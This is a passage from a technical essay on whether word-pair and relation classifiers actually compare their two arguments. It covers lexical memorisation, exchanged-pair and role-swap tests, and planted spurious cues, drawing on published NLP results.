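A linear classifier can detect that a pair has been reversed without comparing the two words. It can reject (animal, dog) because "dog" is not a typical category and "animal" is not a typical instance. Reversing the words of a pair, as *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* does to test whether language models represent the direction of a relation, is therefore a different test from exchanging words between pairs.

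### Scores that can compare the words

The equation for exchanged pairs fails as soon as the score contains products of numbers from x and numbers from y. The simplest such score is bilinear:

s(x, y) = xᵀMy + c = Σ Mᵢⱼ xᵢ yⱼ + c

In the score xᵀMy + c, x and y are the embeddings of the two words, and M is a table of learned weights, one for each combination of a number in x with a number in y. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the first for animals and the second for weapons, so that "dog" and "animal" are (1, 0) and "rifle" and "weapon" are (0, 1). If M has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, xᵀMy equals x · y. With c = −0.5, the correct pairs ("dog" with "animal", "rifle" with "weapon") score 0.5, and the exchanged pairs ("dog" with "weapon", "rifle" with "animal") score −0.5.

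This score gives (animal, dog) the same value as (dog, animal). Any diagonal M has this problem, and *Holographic Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs* (2015) notes that such a model can represent only symmetric relations. A classifier of hypernyms needs either an asymmetric M or the linear terms in addition to M.

Chen, Socher and colleagues (2013), in *Learning New Facts From Knowledge Bases With Neural Tensor Networks*, describe a network that computes several bilinear scores, adds linear terms and passes the result through a further function. It judged whether two WordNet entries stood in a given relation, such as "type of", in a test where half of the cases had been made false by randomly switching entries. It was 75.8% accurate, against 66.7% and 71.9% for two earlier models. That is a modest result for a model that can compare its inputs, but the paper shows that models that could do this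 existed before the 2015 critique.

Levy and colleagues briefly consider another possible fix, the polynomial kernel. An SVM uses a function called a kernel to compare a new pair (x, y) with each training pair (xₖ, yₖ), then adds up the results using learned weights. For concatenated vectors, the linear kernel is x · xₖ + y · yₖ, which compares x with training instances and y with training categories, but never x with y. They note that polynomial kernels also lack the term x · y and "thus suffer from the same flaw".

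The term x · y is indeed missing, but the conclusion does not follow. Squaring the linear kernel gives

(x · xₖ + y · yₖ)² = (x · xₖ)² + (y · yₖ)² + 2(x · xₖ)(y · yₖ)

The last term multiplies numbers from x by numbers from y. The sum of these terms over the training pairs is a bilinear score xᵀMy, with M = 2 Σ αₖ xₖyₖᵀ, so the proof for linear scores no longer applies. With the two-number embeddings above, weighting each correct pair by +1 and each exchanged pair by −1 gives correct pairs a score of 2 and exchanged pairs a score of −2, so a quadratic kernel can separate them even though no linear classifier can.

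It may not do so in practice, because the product (x · xₖ)(y · yₖ) is large only if x resembles a training instance and y resembles the category of that same instance. Training on animals and weapons would help with other animals and weapons but help little with musical instruments. Levy and colleagues tested quadratic kernels, but they published one fitted line for all classifiers together, so the match error of the quadratic ones is unknown.

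They also tried two kernels that do depend on x · y, a Gaussian kernel on the difference and one of their own design. The fitted line fell to match error = 0.618 × recall, so at a recall of 80% the classifier accepts about 49% of the mismatched pairs instead of 75%. The researchers call the improvement in F1 incremental, and on four datasets the better of these kernels was at most four points ahead of the better linear SVM. On Baroni, however, it was nine points ahead, at 0.859 against 0.769. The wrong pairs in Baroni recombine the words of correct ones, so comparing the two words helps most there. The small gains on the other datasets may be due as much to the tests as to the kernels.

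Roller and Erk got a similar result on the same data, which they call LEDS. Their classifier combined scores for how typical each word is with the similarity of the two words, and reached 0.901, compared with 0.794 for a linear classifier on concatenated vectors. Sanchez and Riedel (2017), in *How Well Can We Predict Hypernyms from Word Embeddings?*, found that Baroni was the only dataset to give consistent results, possibly because its pairs fit two properties of hypernymy, generality and similarity. A linear score can measure how general each word is, but measuring their similarity requires multiplying entries of one word's vector by entries of the other's.

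### Memorised words or learned regions?

In *Hypernyms under Siege*, a 2016 comparison of ways to detect hypernymy, the trained classifiers did not show the large drop on a lexical split that Levy and colleagues had reported. The paper suggests that its classifiers might have learned regions of embedding space instead of individual words, and that the earlier ones may have done badly because they had too little training data.

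The arithmetic of lexical splits makes this plausible. If a share p of the words goes to training, about p² of the pairs have both words in the training vocabulary, (1 − p)² have both in the test vocabulary, and the remaining 2p(1 − p) have one word in each and are discarded. Splitting the vocabulary evenly therefore leaves only a quarter of the pairs for training. That matches the description of the 2015 experiment, which discarded about half of the pairs and divided the rest equally. The 2016 experiment discarded about 30% and used roughly nine tenths of the remainder for training, or 63% of all pairs, so its classifiers trained on about two and a half times as large a share of the data.

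The paper did not vary the size of the training set alone, so this explanation is untested. A tester can check it by also training on a random split cut down to the size of the lexical split. Any remaining difference is due to the unseen words. The validation data, which developers use to choose settings, also need their own vocabulary. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* found that classifiers did worse on unseen words when the validation set shared words with the training set, because tuning then rewarded memorisation.

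Roller and Erk provide more direct evidence for learned regions. They trained a linear classifier on each of four datasets and found the words whose vectors were closest to the weights for y. Few of these words came from the training data, which suggests that the classifier had not merely memorised its categories. For LEDS, the closest words were "material", "structure", "object", "process" and "activity".

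They then looked for the contexts closest to those weights. On BLESS and a medical dataset, most came from patterns like "animals such as cats" and "animals including cats", which Marti Hearst had listed in 1992 as signs of hypernymy. The vectors of "animal", "vehicle" and "fruit" all reflect how often "such as" follows each word. A classifier can learn from this which region of embedding space holds category words, and it will then recognise categories it has never seen.

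But the vector of "animal" does not record which words came after "such as". The phrase "animals such as cats" affects the vectors of "animal" and "cat" separately, and neither vector shows that the two words occurred in the same phrase. Levy and colleagues say this is true of all single-word embeddings, and suspect that such vectors may not contain enough information to determine how two words are related. The better results on the Baroni dataset suggest that this is too pessimistic for pairs as dissimilar as "rifle" and "animal", which similarity alone can rule out.

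*Hypernyms under Siege* also tested its classifiers on mismatched pairs. The researchers took hypernym pairs from BLESS and matched the first word of each with a category from another pair, as in (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon). They added 139 of these pairs to the test set as non-hypernyms. The best classifier, a logistic regression on concatenated word2vec vectors, labelled 121 of them (87%) as hypernyms. The categories in those pairs were general words such as "animal", "object" and "vehicle".

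When the test required comparing the two words, the trained classifier's average precision fell from 0.995 to 0.575. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks correct pairs above wrong ones, here among its 100 highest-scoring pairs, and a perfect ranking scores 1. A measure that needs no training, which combines cosine similarity with the share of x's contexts that y also has, scored lower than the classifier on the original test, at 0.818, but rose to 0.882 on the new one.

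This experiment used an ordinary split, so it cannot show whether the classifier had memorised "animal" or learned a region that contains it. The match error that Levy and colleagues measured on unseen words is better evidence for a region. The 87% figure is also less certain than it would be for 139 unrelated pairs, because these pairs share a few general categories.

A lexical split keeps the training words out of the test set but leaves in words close to them. A stricter split holds out a whole topic. Vu and Shwartz (2018) used both in *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment* to test classifiers that name the relation between two words. On BLESS, which has 17 topics, the best linear classifier without multiplicative features scored 0.838 on a random split, 0.706 on a lexical split and 0.699 on a new topic. On another dataset with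 only three topics, the corresponding scores were 0.954, 0.740 and 0.386, though Vu and Shwartz attribute the 0.386 partly to the uneven mix of labels.

Researchers now apply similar splits to large language models. *RankAlign* (2025) trains models on a dataset with only 44 categories. For one test, it held out ten categories, including "jewelry" and "musical instrument", that overlapped little in meaning with the rest. For another, it treated the words as a network linked by the pairs and used an algorithm to divide it while cutting few links. This kept 3,095 of about 4,000 pairs, with no word appearing in both training and test. A random division of the vocabulary would have lost many more pairs.

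### Exchanged pairs as training examples

A developer can add exchanged pairs to the training set with the label "no". Santus, Lenci and colleagues tried this in *Nine Features in a Random Forest to Learn Taxonomical Semantic Relations* (2016), using a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Their classifier labeled pairs as hypernyms, as words that share a category (such as "dog" and "cat"), or as unrelated. Most of its nine inputs were properties of a single word, such as its frequency, but one measured how many typical contexts the two words shared.

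Decision trees can combine inputs in ways that a linear score cannot, so the additivity proof does not apply to them. Even so, the classifier labelled up to 100% of exchanged pairs as hypernyms when their words came from correct pairs in its training set. The ability to compare two words helps little if comparing them does not improve accuracy on the training data.

Santus and colleagues then added 3,200 exchanged pairs to the 3,200 unrelated ones. The retrained classifier mistook only 576 of these 6,400 pairs for hypernyms, so it accepted at most 18% of the 3,200 exchanged pairs. Its overall F1 score fell from 0.907 to 0.84, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the second test also contained exchanged pairs.

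A linear classifier cannot benefit in this way, because no weights can make it accept two correct pairs and reject both pairs formed by exchanging their second words. Vu and Shwartz's results show this on ROOT09. *Path-based vs. Distributional Information in Recognizing Lexical Semantic Relations* (2016) explains that this dataset includes exchanged pairs such as (apple, animal) and (cat, fruit). To address the problem, Vu and Shwartz add the products xᵢyᵢ to the input, which amounts to a bilinear score with a diagonal M. The table gives the best F1 score for each type of input. An asterisk marks the one case where squared differences worked better than products.

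| Classifier and input | Random split | Lexical split |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, y alone | 0.685 | 0.667 |
| Linear, both words | 0.659 | 0.660 |
| Linear, both words and products | 0.846 | 0.779 |
| Non-linear, both words | 0.873 | 0.768 |
| Non-linear, both words and products | 0.888* | 0.816 |

The linear classifier did no better with both words, x and y, than with y alone. Adding products of x and y as features improved its score by almost 19 points on the random split and 12 on the lexical split. Non-linear classifiers gained less because they could already form some combinations of x and y.

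The products seem to show mainly whether two words are related at all. In BLESS, the average cosine similarity was 0.141 for unrelated pairs, 0.279 for hypernyms and 0.426 for words that share a category. A classifier could reject (rifle, animal) just because the words are unrelated. It might then accept (tail, animal) because the words are related and "animal" is a typical category, even though a tail is not a kind of animal. A good test therefore also includes wrong pairs whose words are closely related.

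Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, automatically generated wrong pairs by reversing correct pairs and by replacing one word of a pair with a word from another pair of the same relation. They trained an SVM with a Gaussian kernel for each of nine relations, then tested each SVM on correct pairs mixed with an equal number of random pairs.

| Relation | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
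|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole and part, such as (airplane, cockpit) | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Action and object, such as (zip, coat) | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Group and member, such as (army, ants) | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Hypernymy | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

After the additional training, the classifiers accepted fewer pairs. This was a large improvement for wholes and parts, because the original classifier had wrongly accepted many pairs such as (series, radio). For hypernymy, the loss in recall outweighed the gain in precision. When training and testing used separate vocabularies, the additional training again led to much higher precision but much lower recall.

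These figures do not measure how many exchanged pairs the classifiers would have accepted. The wrong test pairs were words drawn at random, which seldom have a typical category in the right position. A classifier that only recognises categories would reject most of them, which may be why precision for hypernymy was already 0.95 before the change. Measuring match error before and after the change would have given a clearer answer.

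### Texts that connect the two words

Another remedy is to give the classifier information about the pair that neither word's embedding contains. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* searches Wikipedia for sentences in which both words occur, such as "A parrot is a bird". From each sentence, it extracts the path, which is the chain of grammatical links that joins the two words. A neural network turns each path into a vector, and the program averages these vectors, giving frequent paths more weight. In the combined version of the method, the final layer computes a score of the form

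s(x, y) = a · x + b · y + p · v(x, y) + c

where v(x, y) is the average path vector and p holds its weights. The first two terms are the same as in a linear classifier of word pairs. But v belongs to the pair, so the sum of the scores can change when two pairs exchange their categories. Sentences that call a rifle an animal are rare, and the program can use their absence.

The researchers compared this method with the best classifier that used only word vectors. They built a dataset of 70,679 word pairs, of which a fifth were hypernym pairs and the rest were related in some other way.

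| Input | F1, random split | F1, lexical split |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 0.746 | 0.637 |
| Paths | 0.761 | 0.660 |
| Paths and word vectors | 0.901 | 0.700 |

Adding word vectors to the paths raised the score by 14 points on the random split but only four on the lexical one, so much of their value seems to come from words the classifier saw in training. The paper defends this kind of knowledge because, in practice, a new pair usually contains at least one word from the training data, and it helps to know that "animal" is often a category. It becomes a problem when the classifier has nothing else to rely on.

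The network also did worse on the lexical split when it used only paths, even though paths do not depend on memorised words. The researchers attribute this to overgeneralisation. On the random split, the network learned specific patterns, such as "X is a Y published ..." for magazines. On the lexical split, it relied on "X is Y", which also matches "chocolate is a big problem". The lexical split also had a smaller training set, with 20,335 pairs instead of 49,475, which could account for part of the drop.

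The method works only if the two words occur together in the text collection. The dataset included only pairs joined by at least two different paths, yet in a sample of 50 hypernym pairs that the classifier missed, 80% occurred together fewer than 25 times. The experiment also did not measure match error, because this selection rule would have excluded most pairs like (rifle, animal). About 30% of the pairs that the classifier wrongly accepted were hypernym pairs in reverse order, often near-synonyms such as "fiction" and "story".

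More recent methods get information about a pair from a language model, so they don't need to search for texts where the two words occur together. *RelBERT* (2023) produces a single vector for each word pair and outperformed earlier methods on ROOT09, the dataset with exchanged pairs. When a language model processes both words in the same text, its layers combine them before the final score is computed, so the additivity proof no longer applies. The same is true of fine-tuned sentence classifiers, although they can still learn to ignore one of the arguments if their training data allow it.

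## Does the classifier check which things the relation holds between?

Relation extraction is the easiest task for testing whether a sentence classifier uses both arguments. The task is to find the pairs of things in a text that stand in a given relation. A separate program first marks the names, dates and other phrases that could be arguments. The classifier then receives the sentence once for each pair of marked phrases and outputs the relation between them or "no relation".

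A tester can keep every word of a sentence and change only which two things are marked, as in the earlier example about hair loss, but the sentence doesn't need a negation. In "Stress causes insomnia and noise causes headaches", the correct label is "yes" when "stress" and "insomnia" are marked and "no" when "stress" and "headaches" are marked. A classifier that ignores the marks gives both versions the same label, so it must get one wrong, whatever cues it has learned.

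The false pairs must contain the same types of phrases as the true pairs. If the relation is a person's date of birth, a classifier can reject a person paired with a city without reading the rest of the sentence.

### A rule that ignores the arguments

In *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) ran this test on classifiers trained on TACRED, a large collection of sentences labelled with 41 relations. They suspected that the classifiers had learned to assign a relation whenever the sentence mentions it and the marked phrases have the right types. In "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John", this rule correctly gives 1561 as Ed's date of birth, but it also wrongly gives 1561 as John's.

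For some relations, a classifier can often guess the label from the entity types alone. In TACRED, for example, only one relation connects a person with a religion. A RoBERTa classifier given 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that named both labelled 8,156 of them as stating the person's religion. Of 100 of these labels checked by hand, 42 were wrong.

The way people annotated TACRED lets a classifier succeed with the two-part rule. Only 17.2% of the sentences have more than one labelled pair, and only 3.46% have pairs with different labels. If a sentence expresses a relation, the selection method was more likely to choose the pair that has that relation than an unrelated pair of the same types. Most "no relation" examples therefore come from sentences that express none of the relations, and a classifier can do well by detecting whether a sentence expresses any relation. The ordinary test set has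 the same flaw, so testing on it does not reveal that a classifier uses the rule.

To find harder sentences, Rosenman and colleagues ran a classifier based on SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, over more than 10 million sentences from Wikipedia. They looked for sentences where it assigned the same relation to at least two pairs, since one of those labels was probably wrong. They sampled 100 sentences for each of 30 relations and labelled the pairs by hand. The set has 3,000 sentences and 10,844 pairs, and the relation holds for 44% of the pairs.

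The SpanBERT classifier was right on 89.7% of the true pairs but only 42.5% of the false ones. A classifier that ignored the marks would accept true and false pairs about equally often. The table gives acceptance rates for SpanBERT and five other models.

| Model | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, trained on TACRED | 89.7% | 57.5% | 32.2 |
| BERT, trained on TACRED | 70.0% | 35.2% | 34.8 |
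| KnowBERT, trained on TACRED | 84.2% | 37.1% | 47.1 |
| RoBERTa, trained on TACRED | 82.9% | 34.7% | 48.2 |
| SpanBERT, trained to answer questions | 71.5% | 21.3% | 50.2 |
| BERT, trained to answer questions | 62.9% | 29.1% | 33.8 |

All the classifiers used the arguments to some extent, but none used them reliably. The figure for SpanBERT probably makes that model look worse than it is, because the researchers picked sentences on which it was likely to fail. The other three TACRED classifiers were not used to choose the sentences, and they still accepted more than a third of the false pairs.

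The question-answering models had learned to find the answer to a question in a passage. To check whether Mark founded FB, Rosenman and colleagues asked "Who founded FB?" and "What did Mark found?" and accepted the pair if either answer was right. These models did better on false pairs, and the researchers conclude that they pay more attention to the arguments, but the table only partly supports this. The question-answering BERT accepted fewer false pairs than the TACRED version, but it also accepted fewer true ones, and the difference between the two rates was slightly smaller. SpanBERT's difference grew from 32 to 50 points, although the selection had put its TACRED version at a disadvantage.

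Retraining had a larger effect. The researchers added half of the new set to the TACRED training data, enlarging it by about 8%, and tested on the other half. SpanBERT's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 83.4% on false pairs and fell from 89.5% to 85.7% on true pairs. Its score on the ordinary TACRED test barely changed (70.8 before, 71.0 after), so that test alone would not have revealed the improvement. Both halves covered the same 30 relations and were selected the same way, so the experiment does not show whether the classifier would check the arguments of a relation absent from the added examples.

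The researchers recommend labeling every relevant pair in each test sentence. If that is too expensive for training data, annotators who label one pair should at least label all the other pairs of the same types in that sentence.

### Order and role

Causal sentences need a further test, because a classifier may recognise that two phrases belong together and still confuse the cause with the effect. Comparing "Stress causes insomnia" with "Insomnia causes stress" is a start, but a classifier can pass by treating whichever phrase comes first as the cause. Passive sentences reverse the order without changing the claim:

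| Sentence | Is stress the cause of insomnia? | Is insomnia the cause of stress? |
|---|---|---|
| "Stress causes insomnia" | yes | no |
| "Insomnia is caused by stress" | yes | no |
| "Insomnia causes stress" | no | yes |
| "Stress is caused by insomnia" | no | yes |

Three shortcuts each get half of these eight cases right. A classifier that ignores the roles outputs "yes" every time. One that always takes the first phrase as the cause is right about the active sentences and wrong about the passive ones. One that has learned to treat stress as the cause of insomnia in every sentence is right about only the first two sentences.

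*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, the best-known test of this kind, for models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut it targets is assuming that the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". The nouns in HANS make sense in either role, so a model cannot reject a sentence as implausible.

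BERT, trained on MNLI, scored about 84% on the ordinary test. It scored 0% on HANS items that exchange subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. In MNLI, 2,158 examples fit the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting examples, the first sentence has a negation and the second doesn't, so a model can treat them as a special case and keep the shortcut. Other experiments had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so it had enough grammatical knowledge to do better.

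Accuracy on subject-object swaps varies a lot between training runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared BERT models with similar scores on the ordinary test and found that their accuracy on the same swaps ranged from 0% to 66%. A tester should therefore repeat the swap test after each retraining, even on the same data.

McCoy and colleagues also added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training set, after which BERT did very well on HANS. When they withheld some types of example, the improvement did not always carry over to those types. In one experiment, whenever an added example had a passive first sentence, the second sentence did not follow from it. BERT then got 0% right on passive examples where the second sentence did follow, probably because it had learned that a passive means "does not follow". For a causal classifier, the added examples should include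 true and false pairs in both active and passive sentences, or the passive itself can become a cue.

### Role and direction in newer language models

Recent language models handle simple cases well. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) gave models texts with two facts, such as "Ruby eats the tuna" and "Simon eats the guava", and asked what one of the people eats. Every model answered all the calibration questions correctly. The models' internal vectors suggest that the models find the right fact by the order in which the text mentions the people. A harder test would separate each person from the food they eat, as in "Ruby and Simon eat the guava and the tuna, but Ruby dislikes guava".

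*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) rewrote causal texts to mention the effect before the cause. Some large language models did significantly worse on these versions, especially when the text had no explicit causal word.

*Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026) kept the sentence and the answer options fixed and changed only the direction of the question. For example, given a sentence that mentions Niels Bohr and his son Aage, the model has to choose between "child", "father" and an unrelated option, first for the relation from Aage to Niels and then for the reverse. On one dataset, five open models of up to 8 billion parameters had an average score of 35 in one direction and 54 in the other. Replacing the names with placeholders narrowed the gap but did not remove it. On a second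 dataset, the averages with the original names were almost equal, at 56 and 55.

These scores are hard to interpret because the question is ambiguous. The study counts "child" as the correct relation from Aage to Niels Bohr, since Aage is his child. But some prompts define "child" to mean that the subject has the object as a child, which would make "father" the correct answer. Two models scored below 3% in both directions on the first dataset when the prompts had no definitions. Random guessing among three options would score much higher, so these models may have read the question the other way round or failed to answer in the required format. A yes-or-no question such as "Does the sentence state that Aage is Niels Bohr's son?" would avoid the ambiguity.

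Such errors are different from the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is the father of B" cannot answer who B's father is. That model has to recall the fact from training, whereas a relation classifier is given the sentence. Some training methods overcome the curse, and *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) tested whether models trained this way had only associated the two names. The models never produced A when B appeared in the wrong grammatical position, so they had learned more than an association.

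A classifier's score for finding causal passages doesn't measure whether it can identify the cause and the effect. *PubMedCausal* (Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tests the two tasks separately. The best extraction model's most common error was to get either the cause or the effect right, but not both. The paper's main extraction score counts a phrase as correct if its embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with the annotated phrase, so "a higher risk of psychosis" could easily pass as the same effect as "a lower risk of psychosis". *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) uses a more informative scheme, which records whether the direction of each causal link is correct, reversed, unclear or missing.

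Sentence embeddings may make roles harder to learn. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared sentence embeddings from BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon 8B. In all four models, "The lawyer saved the author" was typically closer to "The author saved the lawyer" than to "The author was saved by the lawyer". People judged the passive version to be more similar. As with "causes" and "prevents", a classifier can still learn the difference if doing so helps it label its training examples correctly.

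Such vectors may still contain information about roles. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reconstructed sentence embeddings from each word and its role with an R² of at least 0.93, even for nouns in roles left out of the training sentences. But much of that fit could come from the words alone, so it does not show how strongly the vectors reflect the roles.

### Why one test does not predict the other

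A classifier could score only the verb, accepting "triggers" and rejecting "prevents" in every sentence. It would get a perfect score on a near-antonym test, but it would also accept every sentence whose cause and effect had been swapped. Another classifier, asked whether stress causes insomnia, could check only that "stress" is the subject and "insomnia" the object of a verb close to "causes". It would correctly reject "Insomnia causes stress" but wrongly accept "Stress prevents insomnia".

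BERT models can handle a changed word yet fail when the subject and object are exchanged. In 2019, one BERT trained on MNLI correctly classified 92% of Glockner and colleagues' sentence pairs, which differ by one word, while another got none of the subject-object exchanges in HANS right. The best run in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* got only 66% of those exchanges right.

Embedding models also have uneven abilities. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) altered sentences in several ways and counted how often 29 embedding models placed the altered version at least as close to the original as a paraphrase. This happened for 21% of exchanged roles, 29% of added negations and 31% of antonyms, and the pattern differed between models. The lower figure for exchanged roles does not prove that they are easier, because the study kept only alterations that another model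 confidently classified as contradictions, which may have removed the subtler exchanges.

A test can cover both problems at once by swapping the arguments of verbs that were absent from the labelled data. Wilson and Frank (2026) did something similar with an invented verb, "blorked", in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*. People and language models first learned from active sentences which nouns could be the verb's subject and which could be its object. They then had to place the nouns correctly in passive sentences.

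In one experiment, a new verb's subjects were white things and its objects were red things, a pattern that fits no known English verb. People did about as well on passive sentences as on active ones, but all the language models did worse on the passive ones. When the subjects were people and the objects were drinks, as with "sip" or "gulp", some of the models did no worse on the passive. These models seem to have handled the new verb's roles by treating it like familiar verbs with similar meanings.

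The comparison somewhat favours people, because the researchers excluded participants who had not learned the active pattern, and the largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters. Still, a classifier that assigns roles correctly for "causes" may fail on a verb with few close neighbours. The exchange test should therefore include rare verbs and invented ones whose meaning the text explains, in both active and passive sentences.

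## How does the training data decide which of the two is learned?

The training set in the stress example contains no near-antonyms or denials, so lexical memorisation, neighbourhood learning and the relation itself all fit it perfectly. The data therefore do not settle which rule is right, a problem called underdetermination. Which rule the classifier learns then depends on other influences on training, such as the starting weights, any penalty on large weights and how the model already represents the texts.

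A handful of counterexamples may have little effect on what the classifier learns. Training usually reduces the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose 5,000 training sentences contain "causes" and 20 of them are denials with the label "no". A classifier that cannot recognise denials does best by giving all 5,000 sentences a 99.6% probability of "yes", for an average loss of 0.026. Learning to recognise denials can therefore reduce the average loss by at most 0.026. If 500 of the 5,000 sentences were denials, the lowest average loss without recognising them would be 0.325, so the possible reduction would be about 12 times as large.

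### Planted cues

It is hard to know which cues a classifier could have used in ordinary data, so researchers can plant a cue themselves. In their 2024 experiments, Zhou and colleagues planted several besides the names of countries and cities. In one version, they added "honestly" to all the texts labelled "excitement", two thirds of those labelled "joy", a third of those labelled "amusement" and none of the neutral ones. In another, they added a phrase chosen at random from 15 with similar meanings, such as "frankly speaking". In a third, they used a language model to rewrite texts in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. The table gives macro-averaged F1 scores, first on a test set with the same pattern and then on one with the pattern reversed.

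| Planted cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 0.83 → 0.35 | 0.76 → 0.44 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.71 → 0.49 |
| 15 similar phrases | 0.83 → 0.49 | 0.66 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| Country or city | 0.85 → 0.42 | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.78 → 0.77 |
| Author's style | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.57 → 0.26 | 0.50 → 0.16 | 0.57 → 0.20 |

The country and city names are the best test of neighbourhood learning because none of the test names occurred in training. BERT lost 43 points on them, while the Llama models lost at most two. The version with 15 phrases used the same phrases in training and testing, so it cannot separate neighbourhood learning from memorisation. The Llama models did use other cues that were not tied to a single word, and they lost 31 to 37 points when the authors' styles were swapped.

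Weakening the cue in the training data made BERT rely on it less. In one experiment with Yelp reviews, "honestly" occurred in all the five-star reviews and none of the one-star ones. Zhou and colleagues used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the words of a text, to measure how much the word pushed BERT towards five stars. The average push fell from 1.58 to 0.53 when they reduced all the probabilities of adding the word by a fifth.

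### Cues that are concepts

A whole topic can also become a cue. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier of Yelp reviews, based on Llama 2, that had learned to associate food with positive reviews. Such a classifier might label a complaint about soggy breading as positive. Removing "pizza" from the training data would not help much if "lasagna" had the same effect. This is neighbourhood learning with a region of food words instead of the region around "causes".

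To find such cues, Kocak and colleagues had GPT-4o name the main concept of each text, then calculated how informative each concept was about the label. They trained on texts with the most informative concepts and tested on texts with the least informative ones. To reduce reliance on these cues, they used a small network to alter each text's embedding until a second classifier could no longer identify the text's concept from it. Another network had to reconstruct the original embedding from the altered one, which limited the loss of other information. The method raised F1 by about 10 points on film reviews and two on Yelp reviews.

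Applying this method to the verbs of a causal classifier would be risky. Whether a review is positive doesn't depend on whether it is about food, but the correct causal rule needs information in the region around "causes". Removing that information could make the classifier reject "triggers" along with "prevents".

### Which feature wins when two fit equally well

For a simple linear classifier, one can calculate which of two equally predictive features it will follow. Take a classifier that compares each text's vector with the average "yes" vector and the average "no" vector. Suppose that a verb from the region of "causes" shifts the vector by a, and that asserting a link instead of denying it shifts the vector by b. If the two always go together in training, the averages differ by a + b, and the classifier scores texts along that direction. A denial with "causes" has the first feature but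 not the second, so it lies (a − b)/2 from the midpoint between the averages. Its score is

(a − b)/2 · (a + b) = (|a|² − |b|²)/2

The score is positive whenever a is longer than b. If the verb shifts the vector by 3 units and the denial shifts it by 1, the score is 4, so the classifier accepts the denial even though both features predicted the training labels perfectly.

Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, follow this rule fairly closely, and fine-tuned models follow it less closely. In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, fine-tuned models often learned to detect a single inserted word that hardly changed the average activations, while probes tended to learn features that affected the whole text. Fine-tuned models could also learn the wrong feature. After fine-tuning on Spanish code and English prose, the model classified new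 texts by language instead of by whether they were code. Describing the intended feature in the prompt often corrected the fine-tuned model but had little effect on probes.

The training objective matters too. A discriminative classifier learns the probability of each label given the text. A generative classifier learns how probable the text is under each label and picks the label that makes it most probable. Some researchers have suggested that generative classifiers are less prone to shortcuts, but most of the evidence comes from images. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on text in *Generative vs Discriminative?* and found the opposite.

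Kasa and colleagues had a language model rewrite film reviews in the style of Generation Z or of Shakespeare. In the most uneven training set, 90% of the positive reviews were in the Generation Z style and 90% of the negative ones were in the Shakespearean style. They assigned styles at random in the test set and divided it into four groups by style and label. Accuracy on the worst group was about 27% for BERT, a discriminative classifier, and close to zero for a generative classifier based on GPT-2. A style typical of positive reviews can affect the probability of nearly every word in a text, so it can outweigh the few words that express the opinion.

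BERT and GPT-2 differ in other ways, and the experiments with language models used a single random seed. But the discriminative network again did better on the worst group in a more controlled comparison on artificial data, where the two networks had 17,410 and 18,440 parameters and the shortcut matched the label 90% of the time. GPT-2 did better on some tests when it read the text first and then predicted the label as the next word. For a medium-sized GPT-2 trained on online comments, this raised worst-group accuracy from 27% to 53%.

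A model may also learn one cue but not another that is just as informative. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained an agent to answer factual questions by searching and mathematical ones by running code. A marker planted in the factual questions later led the agent to make unnecessary searches on mathematical problems. A marker planted in the mathematical questions had almost no such effect, although the imbalance in the data was identical. During training, the agent steadily improved at factual questions but hardly improved at mathematics. A likely explanation is that a cue has more influence when training is also teaching the model the behaviour that goes with it.

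### Are larger models more prone to cues?

In 2023, Tang and colleagues reported that larger models relied more on cues planted in their prompts. A planted word lowered GPT-2's accuracy by an average of 1 point in the small version and 34 points in the large one. But the small version was only 50–52% accurate on ordinary reviews, so it had almost no accuracy to lose.

Their results for OPT, another family of models, are more informative. The table averages the losses over three collections of reviews.

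| Model | Loss with a planted word | Loss with a planted sentence |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 10 points | 30 points |
| OPT 2.7B | 6 points | 34 points |
| OPT 6.7B | 9 points | 31 points |
| OPT 13B | 20 points | 33 points |

Only the largest model's result with a planted word stands out. The planted sentence hurt all four models about equally, so the evidence for a general trend was weak even then.

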